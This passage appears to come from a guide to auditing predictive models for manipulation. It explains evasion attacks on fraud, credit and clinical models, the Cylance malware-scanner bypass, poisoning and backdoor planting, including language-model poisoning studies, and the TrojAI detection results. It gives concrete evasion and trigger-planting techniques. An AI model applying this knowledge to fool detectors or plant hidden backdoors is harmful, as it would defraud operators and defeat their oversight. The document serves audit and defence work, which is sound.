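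The guidance covers device software in general, so a manufacturer could carry out a thorough penetration test without trying to fool the model. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices addresses this by listing threats such as data poisoning, evasion and model theft, but it does not set a maximum success rate for any of these attacks. Some software that only supports a clinician's decision falls outside the legal definition of a device, so not every hospital risk score needs FDA review.

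### Fake faces and the two error rates

Face recognition shows what a measurable security criterion can look like. Someone may try to unlock another person's account by holding up a photograph or wearing a mask, which specialists call a presentation attack. ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing defences against such attacks, defines two main error rates:

APCER = attacks of one type accepted as genuine / all attacks of that type

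BPCER = genuine attempts rejected as attacks / all genuine attempts

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of a given type that a detector accepts, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of honest users it rejects. Suppose a detector accepts 2 of 100 printed photographs and 30 of 100 silicone masks, and rejects 10 of 500 honest users. Its APCER is 2 per cent for photographs and 30 per cent for masks, and its BPCER is 2 per cent. Averaging over all the attacks would give 16 per cent and hide how badly the detector does against masks. BPCER is necessary because a detector could stop every attack by rejecting everybody.

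The standard specifies how to measure these errors but not how many are acceptable, so other bodies can set their own limits. NIST's 2017 digital identity guidelines, since replaced, recommended that a system stop at least 90 per cent of trial attacks of each relevant type. The detector in the example would meet that threshold for photographs but not for masks.

A common measure also makes it possible to compare products. In 2023 NIST reported tests of 82 software detectors from 45 developers against nine types of attack. Some detectors were good at catching two or three types, but none was good at catching all nine. Newer products may do better, but a buyer who sees a single high percentage should still ask which type of attack it refers to.

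The AI Act makes little use of this unusually clear criterion. Its list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a face check for a bank account. Resistance to masks matters most in these systems.

### Why credit and clinical models lack such a test

Testers who hold up a mask to a face recognition system know that they are carrying out an attack. But in a credit application, the same change in the data, such as a paid-off credit card, can be fraud, gaming or real improvement. The bank may have to wait years to learn whether the applicant defaults. A clinical model can be just as hard to judge, because two doctors may honestly describe the same patient with different codes.

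Face images are also much easier to use in a shared test than loan records. NIST can give 82 detectors the same images, but two banks may use different features and define default differently. Neither bank can freely publish its customers' records. Testers would also have to agree on what an attacker can change. A borrower can move savings between accounts in a day but cannot quickly build a ten-year employment history. Without such limits, a tester could make almost any model fail by changing the application until it described a different person.

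These obstacles hinder an industry-wide score more than a useful local one. The insurer could collect confirmed frauds that the model flagged and measure how many would have passed if the claimant had cut the amount by up to a quarter. For the customer in the running example, who avoids investigation below 4,800, any false claim under 6,400 would pass after such a cut. If 46 of 200 confirmed frauds would pass, the rate is 23 per cent, and the model fails a limit of 10 per cent.

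The insurer also needs the second rate, the share of honest claims that the model flags. Lowering the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would catch this customer's false claim of 6,000 even if it were trimmed to 4,500, but it would also send an honest claim of 4,200 to the investigators. The auditor should report trimming separately from other tricks, such as hiding last year's claim, for the same reason that spoof testers report masks and photographs separately. The recoding test for billing claims would give a hospital a similar rate for its risk model.

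The insurer could use such a rate to compare two versions of its own model, but not to compare its model fairly with that of a competitor whose customers and claims are different. The rate would also probably be too optimistic, because the test includes only detected frauds and may leave out the most skilful fraudsters.

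## Testing whether inputs can be manipulated

The trimming test in the insurer's audit plan covers one known trick, cutting a claim by up to a quarter. An auditor also has to look for tricks that nobody has listed. For a model with dozens of features, that usually means having a computer search for them. Security specialists use the term "evasion" for changing an input so that a trained model gives the output the attacker wants.

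### The smallest change that flips a decision

An evasion test is a search for the smallest allowed change that gets a different decision. For a case x, the auditor looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

minimise cost(δ), subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and x + δ ∈ A

Here f(x) is the model's decision on the original case, f(x + δ) is its decision on the altered one, and A is the set of records that the attacker could submit in practice. The cost can be a distance, a sum of money or the number of altered features. The minimum cost measures how close a case is to the boundary between two decisions. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a fixed budget B and counts any change of decision that costs no more than B as a success. This lets an auditor count the cases in which an attacker with that budget could change the decision.

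The fraud score is small enough to solve by hand. The claim of 6,000 in the running example has z = 0.6, and the boundary is at z = 0. If cost means straight-line distance, with thousands, past claims and years as the three axes, the distance to the boundary is z divided by the length of the list of weights:

0.6 / √(0.5² + 1.2² + 0.3²) = 0.6 / 1.334 = 0.45

To make this seemingly small change, the claimant would have to cut the claim by about 170, become a customer five weeks earlier, and have made 0.6 of a claim last year instead of one. The number of claims must be a whole number, and the claimant can't change how long they have been a customer because the insurer has its own records of that. If the claimant can change only the amount, they have to cut it by just over 1,200, about seven times the cut in the straight-line solution.

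The straight-line distance also depends on the units. If the software stored the claim in single units of currency instead of thousands, the same formula would give a distance of 0.49. The shortest route would then leave the amount almost unchanged and remove nearly half of last year's claim, even though the fraudster's real options would not have changed.

### Searching with gradients, queries and substitutes

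With white-box access, an auditor can use the gradient to guide the search. For the fraud score's z, the gradient is the three weights, so it is the same for every claim. In a neural network it differs from record to record, so the attack program takes many small steps. At each step it calculates the gradient for the current record, changes the features slightly in the direction that helps the attacker, and moves any feature that has passed its limit back to that limit. Researchers call this projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* rescaled the features to run from 0 to 1, then took 40 steps of 0.01 and let no feature move by more than 0.1.

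Gradient methods don't work on decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. The auditor can instead submit many altered records and keep the most promising ones. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses a search of this kind called MOEVA. It ranks altered copies of a record by the model's score, the size of the change and how badly they break the rules for a valid record. It then mixes and alters the best copies to produce a new generation, and repeats the process. The auditor must be able to see the model's score to use MOEVA. An auditor who sees only the decision can still repeatedly halve an interval, as in the search that found the limit of 4,800, but this becomes slow when many features can change at once.

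A third approach needs almost no access to the target. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, uses full knowledge of the substitute to build records that fool it, and submits those records to the real model. This works because models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes, but the results vary greatly. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees. Before the attack, the XGBoost model recognised 67.9 per cent of the credit loans it should have refused. This fell to 10.2 per cent on records built with a neural network called VIME as the substitute, but only to 58.5 per cent with another substitute, STG. An auditor who tried only STG would have concluded that XGBoost resists such attacks fairly well.

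How well an attack developed on a substitute model works also depends on the target model. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), a review of attacks on eye-disease models, describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues on photographs of the retina. Images altered to fool one neural network reduced another network's accuracy by 45 per cent, but they reduced the accuracy of a system based on detecting individual lesions by only 0.6 per cent.

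| Search | What the auditor needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The model's parameters | Does not work on models that change in jumps |
| Queries with scores | The score for each test record | Takes many queries, which the operator may notice |
| Queries with decisions only | The decision on each test record | Slow when many features can change |
| Transfer | Data for training a substitute | Depends heavily on the choice of substitute |

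### Changes that a person could really make

Research on evasion developed around photographs, where a small distance between the original and the altered input means that people can't see the change. In tabular data, distance is a much poorer guide to whether anyone would notice a change. An auditor therefore has to ask, for each feature, whether the attacker can change it, whether anybody checks it, and how much money or effort the change would take.

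The fraud score has one feature of each kind. A claimant cannot change the number of years as a customer. Anyone can write a lower amount on the form, but this reduces the fraudster's payout by the same amount. Last year's claim is on file, so hiding it would take an accomplice. If the fraudster's partner has also been a customer for two years and made no claims last year, the partner can file the claim for the full 6,000. This gives z = −0.6, so the claim passes. The auditor should also count easy changes that are gaming rather than fraud if they lead to a wrong decision.

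Simonetto and colleagues write such limits as four kinds of rule, which cover features that nobody can change, upper and lower bounds, the type of each value (the number of claims must be a whole number), and relationships between features. Ben-Tov and colleagues give an example of a relationship from a detector of fraudulent websites. A page whose links are all empty cannot have 20 per cent of them leading to other sites.

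Leaving out these rules can make a model look either less or more robust than it is. The credit researchers' attacks did only moderate damage when limited to features such as income, debts and the purpose of the loan. When the researchers let the attacks alter every feature, the area under the ROC curve fell to between 0.74 and 0.78, instead of about 0.87. Counting impossible changes had made the attacks look much more harmful than they were. *TabularBench* (2024), a set of standard tests for such models, warns that ignoring the rules can also make models look too robust. This is probably because a search that ignores the rules produces many invalid records, which the tester discards, even though a more careful search would have found valid ones.

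An altered record can be possible and still look unusual. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows that a simple gradient attack on census records moved them visibly away from the pattern of genuine records, so a check for unusual records could catch them. An auditor should therefore run altered records through every check that the operator applies before the model.

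Limits on the size of a change need the same scrutiny. In the credit study, a feature could move by a tenth of its range. The highest income in the original data was $8.7 million and the median was $64,000, so a tenth of the income range would be more than 13 times the median. The researchers removed some extreme values before training, which may have reduced the problem. An auditor can avoid the problem by setting the limit in dollars.

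Writing the rules by hand takes time, so Ben-Tov and colleagues had a program derive them from the data. For one bank's marketing records, they chose 5,000 rules that accepted 88 per cent of genuine records not used to derive them and caught 75 per cent of deliberately corrupted ones. About one genuine record in eight therefore broke a rule, so an auditor who relied on the rules would dismiss some realistic attacks as impossible. For a model with three features, it is better to ask a claims handler which inputs are realistic.

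### Robust accuracy and attack cost

The usual measure of the damage is robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = cases still classified correctly under attack / all cases tested

In the trimming example, 46 of 200 flagged frauds got through, a success rate of 23 per cent. Suppose the model had also missed 50 other frauds without any trimming. Its ordinary accuracy on all 250 is then 80 per cent. Under attack it still catches 154, so its robust accuracy is 154 / 250, or about 62 per cent. A supplier can choose whichever figure sounds better, so an audit report should always state the total used to calculate each percentage.

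A measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit. Simonetto and colleagues count a case as correctly classified if their search finds no valid altered record, but the search may have missed one, so a better search can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged.

The effort an attack takes is just as informative. Ben-Tov and colleagues count how many features an attack alters and measure the largest alteration against that feature's normal spread. Their successful attacks changed 15 to 30 per cent of the features on average, or two or three of the ten features in a website detector. For the fraud score, money is a better measure. Trimming costs the fraudster just over 1,200 and still brings in almost 4,800 for a false claim. An auditor should also record the number of queries and the computing time. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* includes both in its criteria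 for judging an attack, along with whether the altered record still has the same meaning.

### Experiments on credit, phishing and intensive care

Simonetto and colleagues ran a fast gradient search first, then used the slower MOEVA only on cases where the search had failed to change the model's prediction. Djilani and colleagues later ran this combined attack on nine models, using data on loans, phishing web addresses and intensive-care patients. They measured how many cases the models correctly identified in the class an attacker would want to escape, such as loans that the lender should refuse.

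| Data | XGBoost, before and under attack | STG, before and under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 67.9%, 10.3% | 66.0%, 52.6% |
| Phishing addresses | 97.4%, 16.3% | 93.3%, 56.9% |
| Intensive care | 80.4%, 35.7% | 77.6%, 63.6% |

XGBoost did slightly better than STG on ordinary data in all three tasks, but STG did far better under attack. Newer general-purpose models for tables, which learn from examples supplied with each request, offered no protection against these attacks. The score of one such model, TabPFN, fell from 59.7 to 9.0 per cent on the loan task. These are worst-case results, because the attacker had full access to the model and nobody checked the altered applications by hand.

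The best-known repair is adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked records with the correct labels to the training data. Simonetto and colleagues found that its results varied widely between models. On the loan data, it raised the robust accuracy of one neural network, RLN, from 0 to 63 per cent and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy, but it cut the ordinary accuracy of another model, STG, from 66.4 to 15.6 per cent. A retest after this repair should therefore repeat the ordinary accuracy tests as well as the attack.

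### A mortality model and altered mammograms

Medicine has many published evasion tests, but few concern risk scores, so an auditor of a hospital's risk score has few earlier tests to copy. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 papers on the security and privacy of healthcare AI. Of these, 43.8 per cent were about evasion. Diagnosis from images was the subject of 41.1 per cent, and prediction of disease risk was the subject of about 2 per cent.

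Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) described an early experiment on patient records in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a neural network to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using 37,559 records from a Boston hospital. Each record had 19 measurements, such as heart rate and blood sodium, over 48 hours. The model predicted well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.909. They then used its gradients to search for ways to alter its predictions by changing as few entries as possible.

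Sun and colleagues could change the model's prediction from survival to death for more than half of the patients it had correctly predicted would live. They did this by altering about 3 per cent of the entries (27 of 912), none by more than 15 per cent of the measurement's range. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder. The altered entries were mostly recent measurements. Sodium and creatinine (a waste product that shows how well the kidneys work) were among the most sensitive measurements for changing predictions in either direction.

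Sun and colleagues wanted to find the measurements where an error would matter most, not to show that somebody would attack such a model. Staff could then take extra care with those measurements. An evasion test is a sensible way to find them, because a badly calibrated instrument can change a record just as an attacker can. However, the researchers put no strict medical limits on the changes, so some of the altered records may describe patients who could not exist. A hospital would want a doctor to review a sample of the records before it relied on the ranking.

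*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested both a breast-cancer classifier and the doctors who might catch its mistakes. The researchers trained the classifier on mammograms from 1,284 women, then trained image generators to remove cancerous tissue from some mammograms and insert it into others. The classifier missed 42 of the 44 cancers it had correctly recognised before the removal, and it classified 209 of 319 healthy cases as cancer after the insertion. Overall, 251 of the 363 altered images (69.1 per cent) changed the model's result.

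Five breast-imaging specialists then judged which images in a mixture of real and altered ones were real. They identified between 29 and 71 per cent of the altered images. Experience did not seem to help, as the lowest score came from a specialist with 14 years of practice and the highest from one with seven. Zhou and colleagues then trained the specialists on 100 pairs of real and altered images. Two improved, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced got worse, from 44 to 27 per cent. One of the two who improved also began to reject more real images.

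The experiment was limited to one model and images of reduced size, and the specialists had no earlier scans of the same woman to compare. Unlike most evasion tests, it does not necessarily reveal a flaw in the model, because if an attacker removes a tumour from an image, a classifier that reports no tumour has read the image correctly. Adversarial training would not restore the missing tissue, so the hospital would have to prevent or detect changes to its stored images, for instance with the digital fingerprints that Finlayson and colleagues proposed.

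### A malware detector and its maker's reply

A well-known evasion of a commercial predictive model targeted CylancePROTECT, BlackBerry's antivirus product, which used machine learning to judge whether a program was malicious before it ran. In July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber described the evasion in *Cylance, I Kill You!* They had studied the product's code and found that it strongly favoured files resembling a certain video game. To get past it, they copied text from the game's files onto the end of malicious programs. The text did nothing when the programs ran, so the programs remained just as harmful.

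According to Skylight, the technique worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. BlackBerry Cylance replied that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances and was not a universal bypass. It said that it had already corrected the version of the model running on its own servers and that customers would receive an update within days. The company also removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering.

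The company had a fair point that another component might have stopped a program the model let through. An auditor should therefore report separately how many attacks get past the model and how many get past the whole product. The weakness still mattered, because the model was the product's main selling point and the attack took almost no effort to carry out. Finding the weakness took skill and close study of the software, but after that anyone could have copied the trick without understanding it.

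The case also suggests a simple test for other models. The auditor lists everything an attacker can freely add to an input, adds these things to known bad cases, and checks whether the scores improve. For a model that screens job applicants, the addition might be a paragraph of impressive words in white text at the bottom of a CV.

### Weak tests and adaptive tests

A model can pass an evasion test because the test was poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied, at least partly, on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Images that fooled the models still existed, but the usual search could no longer find them. Searches designed to get around this obstacle defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other one in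 part.

The insurer could make the same mistake by rounding every claim to the nearest thousand before scoring it. A small change in the amount would then usually not change the score, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere and a gradient search would stop where it started. A careless tester might wrongly report that nobody can evade the model. A claim of 4,499 would count as 4,000 and pass, and somebody who repeatedly halved the range of possible amounts would find this in about ten attempts. Rounding would lower the customer's limit from 4,800 to 4,500 without preventing evasion.

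In an adaptive test, the tester knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. For the rounded fraud score, the tester could leave out the rounding when calculating the gradient, then check whether the attack works on the real system. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they chose from recent conferences. Most of the defences' inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but had not adapted them well enough. Inventors have little incentive to break their own work, which is a strong reason to have an independent auditor do the testing.

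Weak attacks can also make tabular models look more robust than they are. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a credit model that recognised 69.5 per cent of the bad loans. An older gradient attack left that figure unchanged, while their combined attack reduced it to 7.9 per cent. On data about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, gradient attacks failed against all five models. A search that repeatedly queried the model reduced one model's robust accuracy from 96.1 per cent to zero. A search ten times as long reduced two more to zero, but the other two withstood it. An auditor should therefore keep lengthening a search until the result stops falling, and report the length.

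Comparing attacks also helps show what each one misses. In experiments by Djilani and colleagues, a direct attack on a random forest, another method based on decision trees, left its robust accuracy on the loan data at 27.5 per cent. Records built to fool a substitute model reduced it to 6.5 per cent. The second attack required less access to the random forest but did more damage, so the direct attack must have missed many weaknesses.

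A surprisingly good result should also raise suspicion. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, credit models adversarially trained against gradient attacks reached areas under the ROC curve of about 0.95 to 0.98 on attacked loans, compared with about 0.90 for ordinary models on unaltered loans. An attack should not make bad loans easier to recognise. One possible explanation is that the attack left a pattern in the altered records that a real applicant would not leave, and the models learned to detect it. The study also found that this training protected much less against random extreme values than against gradient attacks, and that training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results.

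Adaptive tests are expensive because somebody has to study the particular model and often write new code. A commissioner who wants one should put it in the contract, require the developer to explain every defence to the auditor, and allow time for attacks that fail at first.

### Whether real attackers would bother

Most criminals have easier options than calculating gradients to manipulate a model's inputs. Chang and colleagues describe phantom billing, in which a clinic charges an insurer for treatment the patient never received. In one group of American healthcare fraud cases, prosecutors charged 193 people, including 76 doctors and other medical professionals, over losses of $1.6 billion. Someone who wants to disrupt a hospital can install ransomware on its outdated computers or trick an employee with a forged email.

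Instead of trimming a false claim of 6,000, a fraudster can more easily split it into two claims of 3,000 and file both this year. The model counts only last year's claims, so each scores about 0.29, and the fraudster receives the full amount. A search that alters one record at a time would miss this split.

The objection is strongest when the attacker would first have to break into the system. Someone who can alter 27 entries in a patient's record could do more direct harm by deleting a drug allergy. For a model like the one Sun and colleagues tested, a hospital should spend money on access rights before paying for an elaborate evasion test.

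The argument that manipulation is too difficult to be a practical threat is much weaker when outsiders routinely supply the input, as they do with insurance claims, loan applications and files sent to a virus scanner. Someone who trims an insurance claim to avoid being flagged is evading the model, and this takes no mathematics. Malware writers can buy a copy of the scanner and practise on it as often as they like. A difficult attack also becomes easy once someone publishes or sells the result, as happened in the Cylance case.

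For the insurer, the auditor could reasonably start with the tricks that claims handlers have already seen, then test those that need a second account or an accomplice, and run an automated search last. The search may add little if the model has three features, but with 200 it may well find an easier trick than any the staff could describe. The auditor should then try that trick with a realistic test claim before reporting it as a weakness.

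## Testing for tampered training data and hidden backdoors

A fraudster who trims a claim doesn't change the insurer's fraud-scoring model, but someone who can alter old claims can, because the insurer will train the next version on them. Tampering with training data this way is called poisoning, and the signs an auditor should look for depend on the attacker's goal.

An attacker who wants to ruin the model might relabel a third of the old frauds as honest. The retrained model would miss frauds of every kind, and an ordinary accuracy test would show this as long as the test claims came from a source the attacker could not alter. A claims handler who wants a friend's claims to pass would relabel only the old frauds that resemble the friend's claims. The model would then misjudge a few chosen cases and stay accurate on the rest.

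A backdoor works on any case that contains a chosen trigger. Suppose the insurer adds the garage that will repair the car as a fourth feature of the fraud score, and training gives each garage its own weight. A gang inserts 300 invented claims into the old records, all naming the same small garage and marked honest. Training then gives that garage a negative weight, say −3, while most garages stay near 0. If the false claim of 6,000 in the running example names that garage, it now scores 0.08 instead of 0.65. The same customer could claim almost 10,800 through that garage without being investigated.

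*Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from insurance, notes that the distinction between backdoors and other poisoning is unclear in tabular data, because the trigger has to consist of ordinary feature values. It adds that an attacker might need to alter only one branch's data.

### Why ordinary validation misses a backdoor

Validation measures accuracy on a normal mix of claims, hardly any of which name the gang's garage. If 2 of 10,000 test claims name it and the model gets both wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points. Measured accuracy can even rise if the developer sets aside some of the old claims for testing, because these will include some of the gang's invented claims, still marked honest, and passing them will count as correct.

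Experiments confirm that a model's accuracy reveals little about whether it has a backdoor. *CatBack* (2025) describes a way of planting backdoors in models trained on tabular data. On one dataset, XGBoost, the tree-based method from the evasion tests, stayed about 85 per cent accurate on ordinary records whether 1 or 10 per cent of the training data was poisoned. The trigger worked at least 98 per cent of the time in both cases.

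*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) evaluates attacks by the poisoned model's accuracy on clean data, compared with an unpoisoned model, and by the share of inputs containing the trigger that get the attacker's chosen answer. An auditor can easily measure the first, but measuring the second requires knowing the trigger, which the attacker has hidden.

### Checking records by hand

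The most direct test is to trace training records back to their origin. Suppose the insurer has 100,000 old claims, including the gang's 300, and the auditor checks 500 at random. Even if the auditor recognised every poisoned record on sight, the chance of seeing none of them would be

(1 − 300 / 100,000)^500 ≈ 0.22

The check therefore misses the whole attack about 22 per cent of the time. Checking about 1,000 records reduces this to 5 per cent. But these figures assume that the auditor recognises every poisoned record on sight, which is optimistic because a competent gang would make its claims look ordinary. If the auditor recognised only one poisoned record in five, a check of 500 records would miss the attack 74 per cent of the time.

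Spreading the sample evenly over the insurer's branches hardly helps. If there are 50 branches with 2,000 claims each, and all 300 poisoned claims are in one branch, an auditor who checks ten claims per branch will miss all of them about 20 per cent of the time. An auditor with reason to suspect the right branch could check just twenty claims there and miss the attack only 4 per cent of the time, again assuming the auditor recognises a poisoned claim on sight.

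A better solution is an automated check of every record. An honest claim normally ends in a payment, so the auditor can match all 100,000 claims against the insurer's bank statements. Invented claims would have no matching payment, however ordinary they looked. This check would not expose a handler who relabelled genuine claims. To detect that, the auditor would need the investigators' files.

### Whether 100 to 500 poisoned records are always enough

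The sampling calculation depends on how many records an attacker needs to poison. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) puts the number at 100 to 500, regardless of the size of the dataset. If so, 300 poisoned records would work just as well in a dataset of ten million, where a random check of 500 records would miss them all more than 98 per cent of the time.

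The paper draws on 41 earlier studies and reports no new attacks. Its table of evidence covers language models, image classifiers and agents that learn by trial and error, but no models that predict risk from tabular patient data. For language models, the table cites experiments by Wan and colleagues and by Rando and Tramèr. For image classifiers, it cites *BadNets*, an early backdoor experiment by Gu and colleagues, and a 2018 attack by Liu and colleagues. The evidence on trial-and-error agents comes from simulations by Rathbun and colleagues.

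Some of these sources support the claim poorly. The table cites the 2018 attack for vision transformers, a type of image network that appeared only in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that this attack retrained a finished model on artificial data, without access to the original training set. It therefore provides little evidence about how many bad records can go unnoticed in a large training set. The two papers also give different figures for how much of the training data Rando and Tramèr's attack needs. Abtahi puts it at less than 1 per cent, while Reese and colleagues put it at about 5 per cent, which would be 5,000 of 100,000 examples.

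The best support for a fixed number is a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, whose title states that poisoning language models takes a "near-constant number" of poisoned samples. Abtahi attributes this to repetition, since three to five passes through the training data turn 250 poisoned samples into 750 to 1,250 exposures, which is supposedly enough however much clean data there is.

This explanation leaves out the clean records that also contain the trigger. Suppose a tenth of all claims are fraudulent, and the gang's small garage has 20 real claims in the records, 2 of them fraudulent. Adding 300 invented honest claims cuts its apparent fraud rate from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent. At a large garage with 6,000 real claims, the same 300 would cut the rate only to 9.5 per cent. If the insurer had ten times as much data, the small garage would have 200 real claims, and adding 300 invented ones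 would cut its rate only to 4 per cent.

The claim does not hold in general for tabular risk models. A few hundred records may be enough if the trigger is a value or combination that almost never occurs naturally, and the insurance case study mostly used less common values because models learn the pattern faster. With a common trigger, the attacker needs more records as the dataset grows. The *CatBack* results don't settle the question, because even their lowest poisoning rate, 1 per cent, would mean 1,000 records out of 100,000. Abtahi rates the two scenarios closest to tabular risk models, organ allocation and intensive care rationing, as low-confidence extrapolations.

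An auditor with the training data and code can measure how many tampered records it takes to plant a backdoor in a given model. The auditor adds 50, 100, 300 and then 1,000 records with an invented trigger to a copy of the data, retrains the model each time, and notes how many records it takes for the trigger to work. For the fraud score this would take minutes. The result also shows how large a sample the manual check needs.

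### Retrained models, odd records and trigger searches

Retraining can also help locate poisoned data. The auditor trains the fraud score 50 times, leaving out a different branch's data each time, and compares the results on the same test claims. Without the tampered branch, the model no longer gives the gang's garage a weight of −3, and scores for claims that name the garage jump from 0.08 to 0.65. A jump like this suggests tampering but doesn't prove it, since a branch may have unusual but genuine customers. The test takes little computation for a small model and a great deal for a large neural network. Abtahi suggests comparing a model with its own earlier versions, which needs no retraining, but nobody has yet validated the proposed system in a hospital.

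A search for outlying records flags entries that resemble each other too closely or combine values that rarely occur together. For example, three hundred honest claims from a tiny garage would stand out. However, attackers can choose less conspicuous triggers. In one TrojAI test, the test team gave the trigger features either their rarest or their most common values. A search for rare values would be much less likely to find the common ones.

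If the training data are unavailable, the auditor can look for the trigger in the finished model. Unlike in an evasion test, the auditor is looking for a single change that gets nearly all claims past the model. The auditor could take 1,000 flagged claims, substitute each garage's name in turn, and count how many claims then pass. This works for a trigger made of one value, but there are far more candidates if the trigger combines several. A model with 20 features of 50 possible values each has 1,000 single values to try, 475,000 pairs and more than 142 million triples. For neural networks, programs can avoid trying every combination by using trigger inversion, which follows the gradient backwards from the attacker's desired answer to a likely trigger.

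The auditor can also inspect the model's internals. Anyone who reads the fraud score's list of weights can see that one garage has a weight of −3. No single weight reveals a backdoor in a neural network, so researchers calculate statistics from the weights of many clean and backdoored networks and train a second model to tell the two kinds apart.

### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI, a research programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), started in 2020. It tested whether trigger searches, weight inspection and other methods could find backdoors in finished models. It largely excluded screening of training data, because organisations often buy models without seeing the data.

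The test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from small malware detectors to language models with billions of parameters. Research teams received some labelled examples, built detectors, and sent them to NIST, which ran them on unseen models on computers cut off from the internet.

Reese and colleagues mainly report the area under the ROC curve, which here measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. Each figure below comes from one team's method.

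| Models tested | Inspecting the weights | Searching for triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Road-sign classifiers, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The models most like a risk score were small networks that used 135 numerical features to classify PDF files as malicious or not. Weight inspection reached 0.99 on these. This is encouraging, but the teams had 120 labelled example networks of the same kind to learn from, while an auditor of a hospital's risk model usually has one model and no examples.

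These figures are not detection rates, which depend on how suspicious a model must look before the detector flags it. They also come from TrojAI's collections, where half the models had backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. In those collections, nine out of ten flagged models would have a backdoor. If only one model in a hundred had a backdoor, one in twelve flagged models would have one. A positive result is therefore a reason to examine the model and its data more closely, but weak grounds for accusing a developer.

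Some false alarms occur because clean models can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so an auditor who finds such a shortcut should report it as a vulnerability without claiming that somebody planted it.

The detectors also did poorly under new conditions. Most of those that did well on image classifiers in December 2020 did poorly on another set two months later. Four detectors had perfect scores on a small set of language models whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time, but on models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Less reliable triggers made little difference for a set of question-answering models, however.

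Late in the programme, the teams also tried to repair models. Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to serve the backdoor, and fine-tuning trains it further on clean data. One method, SEAM, first trains the model on random labels until neither its original task nor its backdoor works, then retrains it on the task. Repairs can also make a model less accurate. In a test on image classifiers, simple pruning left triggers working 24 per cent of the time and reduced the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to 51 per cent. A more elaborate method, trained on 288 example networks to correct a network's internal signals, left triggers working 7 per cent of the time and kept clean models at 98 per cent accuracy.

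Reese and colleagues conclude that detection is feasible but difficult, that adapting methods from one type of model to another takes substantial work, and that complete removal is still unsolved. They recommend combining checks on the origin of data and models with filters and monitoring during use. They also list cryptographically secure backdoors among the problems for future research.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

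Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in certain settings, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect. They describe one method that works against auditors who can only query the model and another that works against auditors who have full access to it.

The construction against black-box auditors uses digital signatures, codes that only the owner of a secret key can produce but that a program can easily check. The developer adds a hidden check to the model that passes any claim in which some inconspicuous details, such as the last digits of several numbers, form a valid signature of the rest. An auditor who submits test claims would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor. The construction works for any model as long as the signatures are secure, but someone who can read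 the code might notice the check.

The white-box construction applies to a method that draws many random features, each a wavy function of the inputs, and then trains a simple linear model on them. The dishonest developer uses the right training program and data, but secretly draws the random numbers from a slightly patterned distribution. Someone who knows the pattern can reverse almost all of the features, and therefore the decision, by adding the same small change to any input.

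To find the backdoor, the auditor would have to tell the patterned numbers from truly random ones. The proof assumes that no efficient program can do this, an assumption closely related to those behind lattice cryptography. If the assumption holds, an auditor with the architecture, all the parameters and the training data still cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Trigger searches and weight inspection would both fail, as would any other test that a computer could finish in a reasonable time.

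The proof does not show that every type of model can hide such a backdoor from a white-box auditor. The fraud score has no random features, so an auditor can still check it by retraining. TrojAI's good results don't contradict the proof, because its test team used simpler methods to plant backdoors.

The white-box construction also depends on who controls the random numbers. An auditor could retrain the model with numbers that the developer can't influence. The new parameters would differ from the old ones even without a backdoor, so the insurer would have to use the new model instead. RNGGuard, a tool by Prabhu and colleagues, finds the random functions in a machine-learning library and replaces insecure ones while the program runs. It could protect an honest developer from a tampered library, but a dishonest developer could leave it out.

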